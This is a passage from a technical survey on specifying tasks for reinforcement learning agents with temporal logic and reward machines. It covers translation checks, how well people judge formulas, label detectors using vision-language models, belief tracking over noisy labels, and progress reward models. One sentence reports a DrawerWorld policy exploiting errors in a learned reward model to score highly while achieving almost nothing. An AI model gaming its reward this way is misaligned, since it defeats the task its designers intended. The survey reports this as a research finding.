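This translation resembles English, but its extra "and"s require the light to be on and off at the same time. A satisfiability check would have caught the mistake.

Spot can also test whether deleting part of a formula changes its meaning. For example, F(s ∧ F s), the faulty translation of "go to the store twice", is equivalent to F s, which suggests that the formula doesn't capture "twice".

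A formula can be satisfiable in general but not in the agent's situation. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a language model's translation of "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there". With m for being at the monument and p for taking the picture, the model wrote F(m ∧ p) ∧ G m instead of F(m ∧ p ∧ G m). The misplaced bracket requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step, so a robot that starts anywhere else has already failed. Another example is F(r ∧ X b), which requires the agent to reach a blue object one step after a red one. No path on a grid satisfies it if no red object is next to a blue one. To detect such errors, a program needs a model of the environment in which it can search for a path that satisfies the formula.

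These checks don't detect a sensible formula with the wrong meaning. All three translations of "go to red, then blue" pass them. More than half of NeuroNL2LTL's outputs passed its checks but were wrong.

### Example traces

Example traces add information about what the speaker wants. English and colleagues suggest that a translator could use them to grade its own attempts without a person's help. But the traces help only if they are relevant to the mistake. Paths A and C, for example, don't reveal that a formula leaves out blue.

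If two candidate formulas are not equivalent, a program can find a trace that satisfies one and violates the other, show it to the user and ask whether the behaviour is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this method to find a formula without a translator. Their program lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far, and compares its current best guess with the rest. In their example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another:

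G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

By rejecting the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", the user eliminates a rival formula that requires only a delivery at some point after each pickup. The program finds the right formula after the user has judged 16 traces and given one hint in plain English. Without the hint, the user has to judge 20 traces.

In tests on 36 formulas, the program found the right one every time when it compared all the candidates, which numbered up to 5.1 million. After an initial ten traces, it needed 6.2 more on average, or 2.5 if the environment limited which traces were possible. However, these tests used a simulated user who answered every question correctly. A real user might make a mistake, and a single wrong answer would eliminate the right formula.

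A translator could shorten the process by supplying a few candidates. For "go to red, then blue", two questions are enough. But if all the candidates have the same mistake, such as a missing ban on triangles, comparing them won't reveal it. Roy and Huang point out that an earlier interactive method by Gavran and colleagues could miss the right formula because it considered only a restricted set. Listing every formula avoids this, but the number of formulas grows exponentially with their size. By Roy and Huang's count, the delivery formula has size 7 and the running example, F(r ∧ F(b ∧ F g)) ∧ G ¬t, has size 11.

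### Translating the formula back into English

Bayat and colleagues show the user a sentence instead of a trace. Fixed rules convert the formula back into English, so G φ becomes "always φ holds" and φ U ψ becomes "φ holds until ψ holds". The user must confirm this sentence before the system builds a controller for the robot. A language model adds an explanation, but the user approves only the rule-based sentence. This is sensible because a language model might describe a plausible formula instead of the one it was given.

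Back-translation should expose reversed conditions. Someone who wanted to keep a robot out of the kitchen while the floor is wet would probably notice the error in "always, if the floor is not wet, the robot is in the kitchen". Back-translation is less useful when the mistake is hard to see in English. For example, the rule for U reproduces the word "until", which is ambiguous. The formula F(r ∧ F b ∧ F g) allows green before blue, but it becomes something like "eventually red holds and eventually blue holds and eventually green holds", which many people would accept as a clumsy version of the running example. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors users catch at this step.

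### Correcting a translation part by part

nl2spec lets users edit its phrase-by-phrase translations. Its first attempt was right for 16 of the experts' 36 sentences (44%). The researchers then got another 15 sentences right by editing the phrase translations, in at most three rounds each, for a total of 31 (86%).

The tool first translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b to hold at every step. The researchers changed the entry for "b holds as well" to "→ b", and the tool's next translation was correct. They couldn't fix five sentences this way, including "Once a happened, b won't happen again", which the expert had translated as G(a → X G ¬b).

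The researchers already knew which formula each expert had in mind. Their results therefore show how well the tool responds to corrections, but not how often a user would notice that one is needed.

### Asking for help only when uncertain

ConformalNL2LTL, a system by Sundarsingh and colleagues, asks the user for help only when it is uncertain. The user chooses a target success rate, such as 95%, and the system guarantees it under certain assumptions.

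The system writes the formula one symbol at a time. At each step it queries GPT-4o ten times and uses each symbol's share of the valid answers as a measure of confidence. Language models can be confidently wrong, so the system first calibrates this measure on 200 commands with known formulas. For a target of 95%, it works as follows:

1. For each of the 200 commands, find the lowest share that any correct symbol received, either from GPT-4o or from a second model, DeepSeek-V3. If this share is f, the command's score is 1 − f.
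2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and call the 191st q.
3. When translating a new command, keep every symbol with a share of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, for example, the system keeps each symbol that makes up at least 30% of the answers. If only one symbol remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, it queries DeepSeek-V3 in the same way and keeps the symbols that both models support. If more than one symbol still remains, the user chooses.

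The guarantee depends on how the new command's score ranks among the other 200. If the new command comes from the same distribution as those 200, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201, so the probability that it is among the lowest 191 is 191/201, or just over 95%. If its score is among the lowest 191, the correct symbol is among those kept at every step, and the formula will be right as long as the user always picks it.

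Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the system on errands like those in the calibration data, and then on unfamiliar tasks such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring. The table also gives the share of commands for which the system needed the user's help at least once.

| Target | Success, familiar tasks | Needed help | Success, unfamiliar tasks | Needed help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
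| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the results are close to the targets. GPT-4o got 87.4% right when the system always took the model's most frequent answer. Without DeepSeek-V3, the success rates were similar to those in the table, but the system needed the user's help with 30% to 36.5% of commands.

The guarantee doesn't cover the unfamiliar tasks, because they come from a different distribution. With a target of 99%, the failure rate rose from under 1% to 15.5%, while the share of commands on which the system asked for help rose only from 4% to 6%. A user who relied on these requests would have had little warning. Even on familiar tasks, the guarantee is an average over all commands, so the system can meet it while failing on many of the rare, complicated ones.

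Ambiguity also limits the guarantee. In one command, the robot must avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" an item. Avoiding the region and delivering the item could be two separate tasks, or the delivery could start only after the robot reaches street 4. The researchers chose the first reading and counted the second as wrong. They note that a difference in interpretation between a user and whoever prepared the calibration data is also a change of distribution, which can make the translations less accurate.

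### Can people judge a formula?

Several of these safeguards depend on a person who can recognise a correct formula, or at least a correct part of one. Experiments with people give little support to the claim, often made by researchers, that temporal logic is interpretable.

Greenman and colleagues surveyed students from three years of a university logic course, 158 in all, and 29 researchers who had some experience of LTL. They began the project after hearing a roboticist give an introduction to LTL that contained a mistake, which nobody in the audience spotted. After an exploratory first round, they found these error rates:

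| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Participants did better when they only had to decide whether a trace satisfied a formula. About an eighth of the 2021 students' answers showed a misconception, as did about 3% of the researchers' answers.

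When reading formulas, half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 forgot that U requires its second part to come true. When writing them, participants most often left out a G, so that a rule meant for every step applied to only one. Four researchers wrote formulas as if F referred to the first suitable step. One of them wrote F(r ∧ X G ¬r) to express that a light is on at exactly one step, but this formula also allows the light to flash several times, because F can refer to the last flash.

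A person who understands every symbol may still overlook a behaviour that the formula allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) with 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a grid version of capture the flag, with STL rules for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether blue would win with every plan that obeyed the rules, could lose with some such plan, or had no plan that obeyed them. On average they were right 45% of the time, against 33% for random guessing.

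Participants tended to approve the rules and were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed blue to lose. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher but were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred rules written in English to formulas but judged them no more accurately. This is a bad sign for back-translation, which relies on users to reject a wrong sentence.

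*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working through examples improves people's judgement. Its 55 participants judged whether a set of rules "always wins" or "could lose". Some had to draw three winning paths before approving the rules, or one losing path before rejecting them. Accuracy was 62% for those who drew no paths, 66% for those who drew paths without feedback, and 67% for those who drew paths and had software check whether they obeyed the rules. The differences were not statistically significant. Drawing three winning paths may not help much, because a losing one can still exist.

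Both experiments were harder in one respect than checking a translation, because participants had to work out whether unfamiliar rules would win a game, while a user who gives an instruction already knows what it should mean. Neither experiment tested reward machines. Reward machine diagrams might be easier to follow than formulas, although Siu and colleagues found no benefit from showing the rules as decision trees.

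The claim that formal rewards are interpretable needs better evidence than researchers usually give. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic is interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people. The clearer advantage of a formula is that a program can analyse it exactly, for example to find a trace that satisfies one translation but not another.

Siu and colleagues suggest letting users choose between several specifications instead of approving a single one, and showing them examples of the behaviour a specification allows. The two traces for "go to red, then blue" provide both a choice and examples, and a user can judge them without knowing any logic.

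## How does the agent know that a step has been done?

A correct reward machine still gives the wrong reward if its labels are wrong. In the running example, the agent must visit red, then blue, then green, and never a triangle. If the labelling function outputs "red" while the agent is on an empty cell, the machine moves to u₁, and the agent can earn the full reward by visiting only blue and green.

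Researchers obtain labelling functions in five ways, which differ mainly in what somebody has to supply:

| Source of the labels | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Code by a programmer | Access to the simulator's internal state |
| Code by a language model | The same access, and a description of the simulator's variables |
| A classifier trained on recordings | Recordings with correct labels at every step |
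| Questions to a vision-language model (VLM) | Images that show whether each proposition is true |
| A classifier trained on rewards | A formula for each training task, and an environment that already gives the correct reward |

### Code that reads the simulator

Nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods that use formal languages rely on hand-written detectors that read the simulator's internal state, according to Li and colleagues.

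Creus Castanyer and colleagues had GPT-4o write the detectors for their ARM-FM system. The prompt lists the variables the code may read, such as the agent's position, the object it is carrying and the contents of each cell.

Generated code can contain hidden assumptions. In one task, the function for "entered the goal room" returns true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns, which a comment describes as an "example check". This check works only in layouts where those columns are the goal room. Someone who reviewed only the reward machine would see a sensible event name and miss the problem.

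Neither kind of code works on a robot that has only a camera.

### Learning each proposition separately

Li and colleagues avoid hand-written detectors with a method called Ground-Compose-Reinforce, which has three stages:

1. **Ground.** A neural network learns the labelling function from a fixed set of recordings in which every step has correct labels.
2. **Compose.** Someone supplies a reward machine that uses these propositions, and the agent runs it on the learned labels to generate rewards.
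3. **Reinforce.** A standard algorithm trains a policy on these rewards. The agent receives no reward from the environment and no further correct labels.

The recordings therefore only have to show each proposition, whereas a network that learned to reward whole tasks directly would need examples of those tasks.

Random exploration may rarely trigger any arrow of the machine, so Li and colleagues add shaping rewards for getting closer to one. A second network learns from the same recordings how quickly the agent could make each proposition true, and how quickly it could make it false. For GeoGrid's five propositions, this gives ten estimates. If the agent needs k steps, the ideal estimate is γᵏ. To estimate the value V_φ(s) of an arrow's condition φ, the method takes the minimum of the estimates for "and" and the maximum for "or". The value of being in environment state s and machine state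 u is then approximately

V(s, u) ≈ max V_φ(s) · (r + γ v(u′)),

where the maximum is over the arrows out of u, r is the arrow's reward, and v(u′) is a rough value for the next machine state.

Suppose the agent in the running example has visited red and is four steps from the blue circle. Li and colleagues use γ = 0.97 in GeoGrid, and their settings give v(u₂) ≈ 0.737. The estimate is 0.97⁴ × 0.97 × 0.737 ≈ 0.633. One step closer, it is about 0.653, so the agent earns about 0.02 for that step. (They leave the discount out of the shaping term, which weakens its theoretical guarantees but worked much better in their experiments.)

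The minimum can be misleading. The condition for the next arrow is b ∧ ¬t, "on blue and not on a triangle". Suppose the nearest blue object is the triangle and the blue circle is far away. The agent can quickly reach something blue, and it can quickly reach a cell without a triangle, so both estimates are high and so is their minimum. Shaping then draws the agent towards the blue triangle, which it must avoid.

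Li and colleagues tested the method in GeoGrid and in DrawerWorld, a simulated robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes. The GeoGrid recordings were 5,000 random walks of 100 steps. For DrawerWorld, the researchers steered the robot by hand in 350 recordings and never deliberately handled more than one box in the same recording. A hand-written function labelled both sets, although people could label them instead.

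The researchers compared the method with three end-to-end alternatives trained on the same recordings. One network imitated recordings that the researchers had labelled with LTL descriptions. Another imitated the recordings that had earned reward on the test tasks. The third predicted the rewards for the test tasks directly, and the researchers then trained a policy on its predictions. All three had memory of past observations. The table gives average undiscounted returns, and one column shows the better of the two imitation networks.

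| Task | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Without shaping | Learned reward model | Better imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue triangle in order | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The same, repeatedly (rounds) | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 | 0.04 |
| All six objects, partly ordered | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Running example (−1 for a triangle) | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 | −0.84 |
| Lift and hold the red box (steps) | 1,538 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
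| Reveal the green box and lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the best recording, the red box was held for only 736 steps, so the agent did much better than its data. It also learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, which no recording showed. In DrawerWorld, a policy exploited errors in the learned reward model and got high rewards while achieving almost nothing.

The comparison favors a method that needs no examples of complete tasks. The random walks averaged only 0.04 on the first task, so the end-to-end networks had little to learn from. These networks might do much better with many successful demonstrations.

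The detectors' task was also easy because GeoGrid states were small arrays that encoded each cell's colour and shape, and DrawerWorld states were lists of positions. The agent could therefore treat its labels as correct, which is riskier with photographs.

### Asking a vision-language model

Parac, Ardon and colleagues use a VLM, Gemma-4-31B, to label images without further training. In GeoGrid and the robot-arm scene, they ask it about one proposition at a time, such as whether the agent's cell contains a red object, and include one example image where the answer is yes and one where it is no. Querying the model at every step of online training would take too much compute, so they also train a small network to reproduce its answers.

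The results vary greatly between propositions. In this table, precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds.

| Proposition | True in | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, all five | 6.3% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drawer is unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
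| Drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Window is open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

High accuracy means little when a proposition is rarely true. In GeoGrid, a detector that always answered "no" would be 93.7% accurate. For the open window, it would be 63.9% accurate, which is better than the VLM. The figures imply that the VLM answers "yes" for about 40% of the images with an open window and about 30% of those without one, so its answer is very weak evidence of whether the window is open.

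The small network's accuracy in GeoGrid rounded to 100.0%, higher than that of the VLM whose answers it had learned from. Its accuracy for the open window was 58.3%. A likely explanation is that the VLM's few mistakes in GeoGrid were scattered, so the network could not learn them, while the VLM's mistakes about the window followed a pattern that the network copied.

Some propositions describe events that no single image shows. In a 3D room where an agent collects boxes and balls, Parac, Ardon and colleagues gave the VLM all the images of an episode and asked it in which image each object disappeared. The resulting labels had 99.0% precision and 97.0% recall.

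VLM labels can replace true labels when the images are simple. In GeoGrid, agents with detectors trained on the VLM's labels performed as well in online training as agents with detectors trained on true labels.

### Learning the labels from rewards

A detector can also learn without labels if the agent knows the formula and the environment gives the correct reward. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 when the agent satisfies the formula, −1 when it can no longer do so, and 0 otherwise. If the task is "egg, then pickaxe" and the agent receives a reward of 1 at a certain image, that image probably shows the agent at the pickaxe.

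To learn from such clues, the detector gives each image a probability for every proposition. A version of the formula's automaton that works with probabilities converts these into a predicted reward. Training then adjusts the detector so that the predicted rewards are closer to those the agent received.

Training on one task may not be enough to identify the propositions. If the task lets the agent visit the egg and the pickaxe in either order, a detector that confuses the two still predicts every reward correctly. Pannacci and colleagues therefore train one detector on 10,000 formulas, because a detector that confuses two propositions without affecting the rewards for one formula will usually predict the wrong rewards for another.

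In a grid world modelled on Minecraft, the detector became accurate within the first 5% of training. On tasks with a prohibition, agents using the detector had an average return of 0.990, compared with 0.992 for agents given the true labels. In a continuous world of coloured zones, the detector exceeded 95% accuracy. On tasks with more parallel sequences than they had trained on, agents using it scored 0.930, compared with 0.983 with true labels. Both groups failed at tasks with a prohibition in this world, so the detector was not the main problem.

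The method assumes that exactly one proposition is true at a time, so GeoGrid's "red" and "circle" would have to become a single proposition, "red circle". Like LARL-RM, it also needs the true reward during training, which is a more serious limit because an English instruction alone doesn't supply that reward. The method is more useful when an environment already rewards some tasks and users later want the agent to do other tasks that involve the same propositions.

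### How one false detection can spoil an episode

The machine for the running example has no arrows back to an earlier state. After a false "red", it stays in u₁ until another label triggers an arrow, even if the empty cells that follow are labelled correctly. A false "triangle" is worse because it ends the episode.

A missed detection often does less harm than a false one, because an open drawer stays open and the detector can still detect this in the next image. But each image of a closed drawer adds a chance of a false detection, and a single one is enough to mark the step as done.

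Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and the errand takes twelve steps. Two labels matter at every step, the one for the next colour and the one for triangles. The probability that at least one of these 24 labels is wrong is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁴.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured the effect by flipping correct GeoGrid labels at random and counting the episodes in which the machine's state became wrong:

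| Error rate per label | Calculated for 24 labels | Measured, running example | Measured, all six objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% | 11% | 15% |
| 2% | 38% | 37% | 46% |
| 5% | 71% | 64% | 75% |

Longer tasks are more likely to contain an error. With an error rate of 0.5%, a 100-step errand would contain at least one such error in 63% of episodes.

The machine's design also affects whether a detector's mistake can be undone. ARM-FM's machine for fetching a key and opening a door returns to its first state when the agent no longer has the key, so a false "has key" is undone as soon as the detector correctly finds that the agent has no key. The machine has no such transition for the door, so a false "door is open" is permanent.

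### A belief over machine states

RM-VLM, the system that Parac, Ardon and colleagues built, tracks a probability b(u) for each machine state u instead of a single current state. The policy receives these probabilities, called a belief, as input.

To update the belief, the system considers every combination of a previous machine state u and a set of true labels L that could explain the detector's output L̃. Each combination has the weight

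b(u) · P(L | u) · P(L̃ | L).

The system adds this weight to the total for the machine state that u and L lead to, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. The middle factor is the prior probability that the labels L are true when the machine is in state u. The last factor is the probability that the detector outputs L̃ when L is true. It depends on each proposition's true-positive rate (how often the detector outputs "yes" when the proposition is true) and false-positive rate (how often it outputs "yes" when the proposition is false).

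Parac, Ardon and colleagues illustrate the update with a machine that only requires the agent to reach red. They assume a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The detector outputs "red" but neither "circle" nor "triangle". Every GeoGrid object has a shape, so at least one label must be wrong. There are two main explanations:

- The agent is on one of the 58 empty cells, and "red" is a false alarm: 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.037.
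- The agent is on one of the two red objects, and the detector missed its shape: 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.002.

The belief that the agent has reached red rises only to about 6%. If the detector outputs both "red" and "circle", the belief rises to 84%. A system that treated labels as certain would count the task as done in both cases.

The machine's extra states for physical constraints, such as whether a drawer is unlocked, also help. When the drawer is probably locked, a false detection of "drawer is open" has little effect on the belief. A language model writes the prior from a description of the environment, and this prior matched the expert's version in 119 of 120 runs.

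The reward has to take the uncertainty into account as well. For each machine state u, RM-VLM tracks α(u), the total reward that the machine is expected to have paid so far if it is now in u. The agent's reward at each step is the change in

Σ b(u) α(u),

which is the expected total over all machine states. If reaching red pays 1, the agent receives about 0.06 in the first case above and 0.84 in the second. Later evidence can reduce the belief, for instance when further images show that a drawer is closed after all. If the belief that the task is done fell from 0.84 to 0.20, the agent would receive −0.64. Without discounting, the rewards for an episode add up to the final estimate, so a false alarm earns nothing if later images fully correct it. When the belief is certain at every step, the formula gives the machine's ordinary reward.

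### How much does the belief help?

Parac, Ardon and colleagues build on two methods from 2024 that also track a belief. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li and others update the belief from the detector's output alone, without a prior about which labels occur together. Parac, Ardon and colleagues note that this method doesn't specify how to assign reward when the machine state is uncertain. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parac and others learn the machine itself from unreliable labels, but with a simpler reward structure.

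The table compares success rates in the robot scene. "Naive" tracking treats every label as correct, and "simple belief" has no structural prior, as in the earlier work.

| Task | Naive | Simple belief | RM-VLM | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
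| Cube in drawer, window open | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The simple belief did no better than naive tracking on any of these tasks, so probabilities helped only when combined with knowledge of the scene. Part of the benefit may come from differences in the reward machines, because only RM-VLM's had the additional states for locks.

The experiment with flipped labels in GeoGrid is a cleaner test, because all three methods used the same reward machine. At a 2% error rate, success on the running example was 0.70 with naive tracking, 0.75 with the simple belief and 0.85 with RM-VLM. On the task with six objects, the figures were 0.55, 0.00 and 0.79.

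The simple belief may collapse because its prior treats "red" as equally likely to be true or false. Even when the detector outputs "no", that prior leaves a 2% chance that the agent is on red. After 30 empty cells, about 45% of the belief has moved past u₀ although nothing has happened. RM-VLM's prior reflects that red objects are rare and always have a shape, so its belief moves much less.

Closing and locking the drawer and window remained difficult, partly because the VLM is least reliable at recognising whether they are closed. The learning algorithm also mattered. A different one raised success from 0.53 to 0.92 with the same VLM-based reward, but it did worse on the two cube tasks.

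RM-VLM also needs some correct labels, because the researchers estimate the true- and false-positive rates from labelled recordings. Rough estimates are often good enough, but not always. On the six-object task, where the actual error rate was 5%, an assumed rate of 2.5% did no harm, but an assumed rate of 10% reduced success from 0.52 to 0.00.

The update also treats errors in successive images as independent. The randomly flipped labels did have independent errors, but a VLM that mistakes a half-open window for an open one may repeat the mistake in every image. One "yes" multiplies the odds that the window is open by only about 1.3 at the rates above, but twenty in a row multiply them by more than 100, even if all twenty come from the same mistake.

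## Can a reward model track progress without a formula?

A progress reward can be computed without propositions or an automaton. A model takes the instruction and the agent's observations and estimates how much of the task is done, usually as a number from 0 to 1. The agent's reward at each step is the change in this estimate.

A learned reward model has no fixed vocabulary. GeoGrid's five propositions can't express "go to the object nearest the wall", so a reward machine would need a new proposition and a new detector for that command. A learned model also avoids translating the command into a formula, which can introduce errors such as a misplaced bracket. Its progress estimate can rise even before the agent reaches the next milestone.

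Graded feedback of this kind has good experimental support. *VICtoR* (Hung, Lo and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated robot arm to open a box and then pick up a block. With a reward only for finishing, the arm never succeeded. Adding rewards for each completed stage raised the success rate to 22.8%, and adding them for each motion within a stage raised it to 29.7%. When the reward also tracked progress within each motion, the success rate rose to 96.4%. A reward machine can also supply graded feedback, but it needs an extra estimate of how far the agent is from triggering each of the machine's transitions, as in Ground-Compose-Reinforce.

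To track progress without a formula, a reward model needs a memory of what the agent did earlier. In the running example, path A follows the instruction, path B visits the colours in the wrong order and path C crosses a triangle, but all three end with the same image of the agent on the green circle.

### Comparing one image with the sentence

The simplest progress reward uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other does the same for a sentence. The reward R is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so it is high when the sentence fits the image. Lang2LTL uses the same measure to match phrases to landmarks.

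Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this reward in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, each from a single sentence. The humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate. They also found that larger CLIP models gave better rewards.

A single image can show a pose but not the order of three visits. R depends only on the current image, so it is the same at the end of paths A, B and C, and would be even with a larger model.

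Some models compare two images instead. LOReL, one of the methods that Hung and colleagues tested against their own, judges whether the change from the first image of the episode to the current one fits the instruction. It can recognise that a drawer has opened, but it can't distinguish path A from path B, because both paths have the same first and last images. In *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a model so that the similarity changes gradually over a video. This makes the reward smoother during a single action, but it doesn't indicate which action should come next.

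### Estimating progress on shuffled frames

Generative value learning (GVL), a method from Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, gives a VLM the whole video:

1. Reduce the video of an episode to 30 frames.
2. Show the VLM the instruction, the first frame, and then all the frames in random order.
3. Have the VLM estimate the percentage of the task completed in each frame, one after another, with its earlier answers still in view.
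4. Put the estimates back in chronological order.

The shuffling matters because a VLM given the frames in order tends to output steadily rising percentages, even when the robot fails. The first frame serves as an anchor because a video of a drawer opening looks much like a reversed video of a drawer closing.

Ma and colleagues score the estimates by their rank correlation with the true order of the frames in successful demonstrations. A score of 1 means the estimates rank every frame correctly, and 0 means they are unrelated to the order. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro, GVL scored 0.74 on one large robot dataset, whereas a VLM that saw each frame separately scored −0.08. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, GVL's median score was only 0.12, or 0.37 when the prompt included one example with correct percentages.

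GVL's estimates can also be used to give more weight to the useful parts of demonstrations when training real robots. This improved results on four of seven tasks, made no difference on one and worsened results on two. In those two, opening a drawer and removing gears, the camera view did not show progress clearly and the rank correlation was below 0.2. With only ten trials per task, some of these differences may be due to chance.

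Shuffling the images is a problem for instructions about order. Paths A and B consist of the same images: the starting cell, the red circle, the blue circle, the green circle and the empty cell M twice. Suppose GVL assigns 33% to the image of the agent on red, 67% to blue and 100% to green. In chronological order, the estimates for path B rise to 67%, fall to 33% and then rise to 100%. The dip shows that something is wrong, so the rank correlation could be used to reject the episode. But the changes add up to 100% on both paths, so a reward based on them still gives path B full credit by the end. The two images of M are also identical, although on path A the agent has done a third of the errand at the first and two thirds at the second. Parac and Ardon confirmed that GVL's estimates improve when visited objects change colour.

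The ban on triangles is easier for GVL. If any of the 30 frames shows the agent on a triangle, the agent broke the ban, regardless of where that frame belongs in the sequence.

### Can video models tell the order of events?

One could instead show the VLM the frames in order and ask whether they match the instruction. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether VLMs can do this. The dataset has more than 4,000 videos, each containing one to eight actions. Most are from a simulated home, over 900 are real recordings, and 53 are from Minecraft.

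For each video, the model has to pick the matching description from a small set. A model that only recognises objects can often succeed, for example when only one description mentions a banana. The researchers therefore made "permutation" sets, in which every video shows the same actions in a different order. In one video, somebody puts a fork in a sink, turns the water on and picks the fork up again. In another from the same set, somebody picks up the fork, puts it back and then turns the water on. All the descriptions mention the fork, the sink and the water, so the model can only tell them apart by the order of the actions.

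The researchers tested three models:

- CLIP, with the vectors of 32 frames averaged, so that their order could not affect the result.
- ViCLIP, a smaller model made for video, with 8 frames.
- GPT-4o, with 16 frames, which it first described in words and then compared with each description.

CLIP, ViCLIP and GPT-4o all recognised objects well. CLIP and ViCLIP were much worse at recognising an object's state, such as whether a lamp was on, and were poor at judging whether somebody had performed an action correctly. GPT-4o also had trouble with complex actions such as heating food.

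The scores here are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every description equally. On the permutation sets, CLIP and ViCLIP scored barely above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4o did better, but its score fell once videos had more than four actions and had dropped by about half at eight. On ordinary sets with several actions, where the descriptions also differed in their objects and actions, the scores of CLIP and GPT-4o fell little as the videos got longer. CLIP did well on these sets without any information about order, so a high score on ordinary sets is poor evidence that a model can supervise ordered instructions.

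A reward model's task is harder than this test in two ways. The models chose from a few descriptions, one of which was right, whereas an agent in training may do something that no description fits. The researchers also adjusted each score by comparing it with the scores of the other videos in the set, which greatly improved the results. A reward model that judges a single episode has no other videos to compare it with.

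These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current ones can do. But the problem remained in 2026. When Parac and Ardon used Gemma-4-31B to judge whole instructions, their agents did much worse than when they used the same VLM with a reward machine. ViSTa also doesn't test prohibitions that apply throughout a video, such as "never touch a triangle".

### Finding the current stage first

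Stage-aware models divide the problem in two. They first identify which part of the task the agent is in and then estimate progress within that part. VICtoR, the system that Hung and colleagues built, works as follows for "open the light, then open the drawer, then reach the blue block" (to "open" a light here means to switch it on):

1. GPT-4 splits the instruction into stages. For each stage it lists the expected state of every object and the motions required. In the second stage, the light should be on and the drawer closed, and the arm must reach the handle and pull.
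2. A detector finds each object in the current image, and a classifier determines its state. The system selects the stage whose expected states all match. If none match, it assumes the first stage.
3. Another network compares the image with the descriptions of that stage's motions, selects the closest and estimates how far the motion has progressed.
4. The system computes a potential, 36 × (number of motions already completed) + (progress within the current motion). The reward is the change in this potential.

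If the light is on and the arm is pulling the drawer's handle, it has completed two motions, pressing the light's button and reaching the handle. The potential is therefore 72 plus the progress of the pull. VICtoR needs only short videos of single motions for training, which it can combine into longer tasks that it has never seen. This table compares the success rates of agents trained with VICtoR's rewards and with LOReL's:

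| Task | LOReL | VICtoR |
|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, open light | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| Open box, pick up block | 35.1% | 96.4% |
| Open drawer, move block into it | 0.0% | 30.6% |
| Open light, open drawer, reach block | 35.0% | 70.9% |
| Open box, open light, pick up block | 28.9% | 57.7% |

The agents had an advantage that a real robot would lack, because the researchers replaced the object detector with perfect information from the simulator to save time.

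VICtoR has no memory of earlier stages. It works because lights stay on and drawers stay open, so the current image shows what the agent has done. But suppose the agent opens the drawer before switching on the light. While the drawer is open and the light is off, the objects match no stage, so VICtoR defaults to the first. Once the agent switches on the light, all the objects match the third stage, and the agent gets the same total reward as if it had followed the instruction. The success rates wouldn't reveal this mistake, because for this task the researchers checked only the light's colour, the drawer's position and the arm's distance from the block.

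Hung and colleagues tested one kind of wrong order, using a video in which the arm goes straight to the block. VICtoR's potential reflected the unfinished earlier stages, while the potential from LIV, a similarity-based model, kept rising. This shows that VICtoR can detect a skipped step, which is easier than detecting that two completed steps were done in the wrong order.

### Learning stages from longer videos

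Other stage-aware models learn to recognise stages from demonstrations. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem in the training data for T-shirt folding. Many progress models use the share of a demonstration's time that has elapsed as the progress label, so the halfway point is labelled 0.5. But some people take far longer than others to flatten a shirt, so the same flattened shirt could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

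They had annotators mark where each stage began and ended, and then gave every stage a fixed share of the progress scale, equal to its average share of the time. For a frame in stage k, the label is

y = P + aτ,

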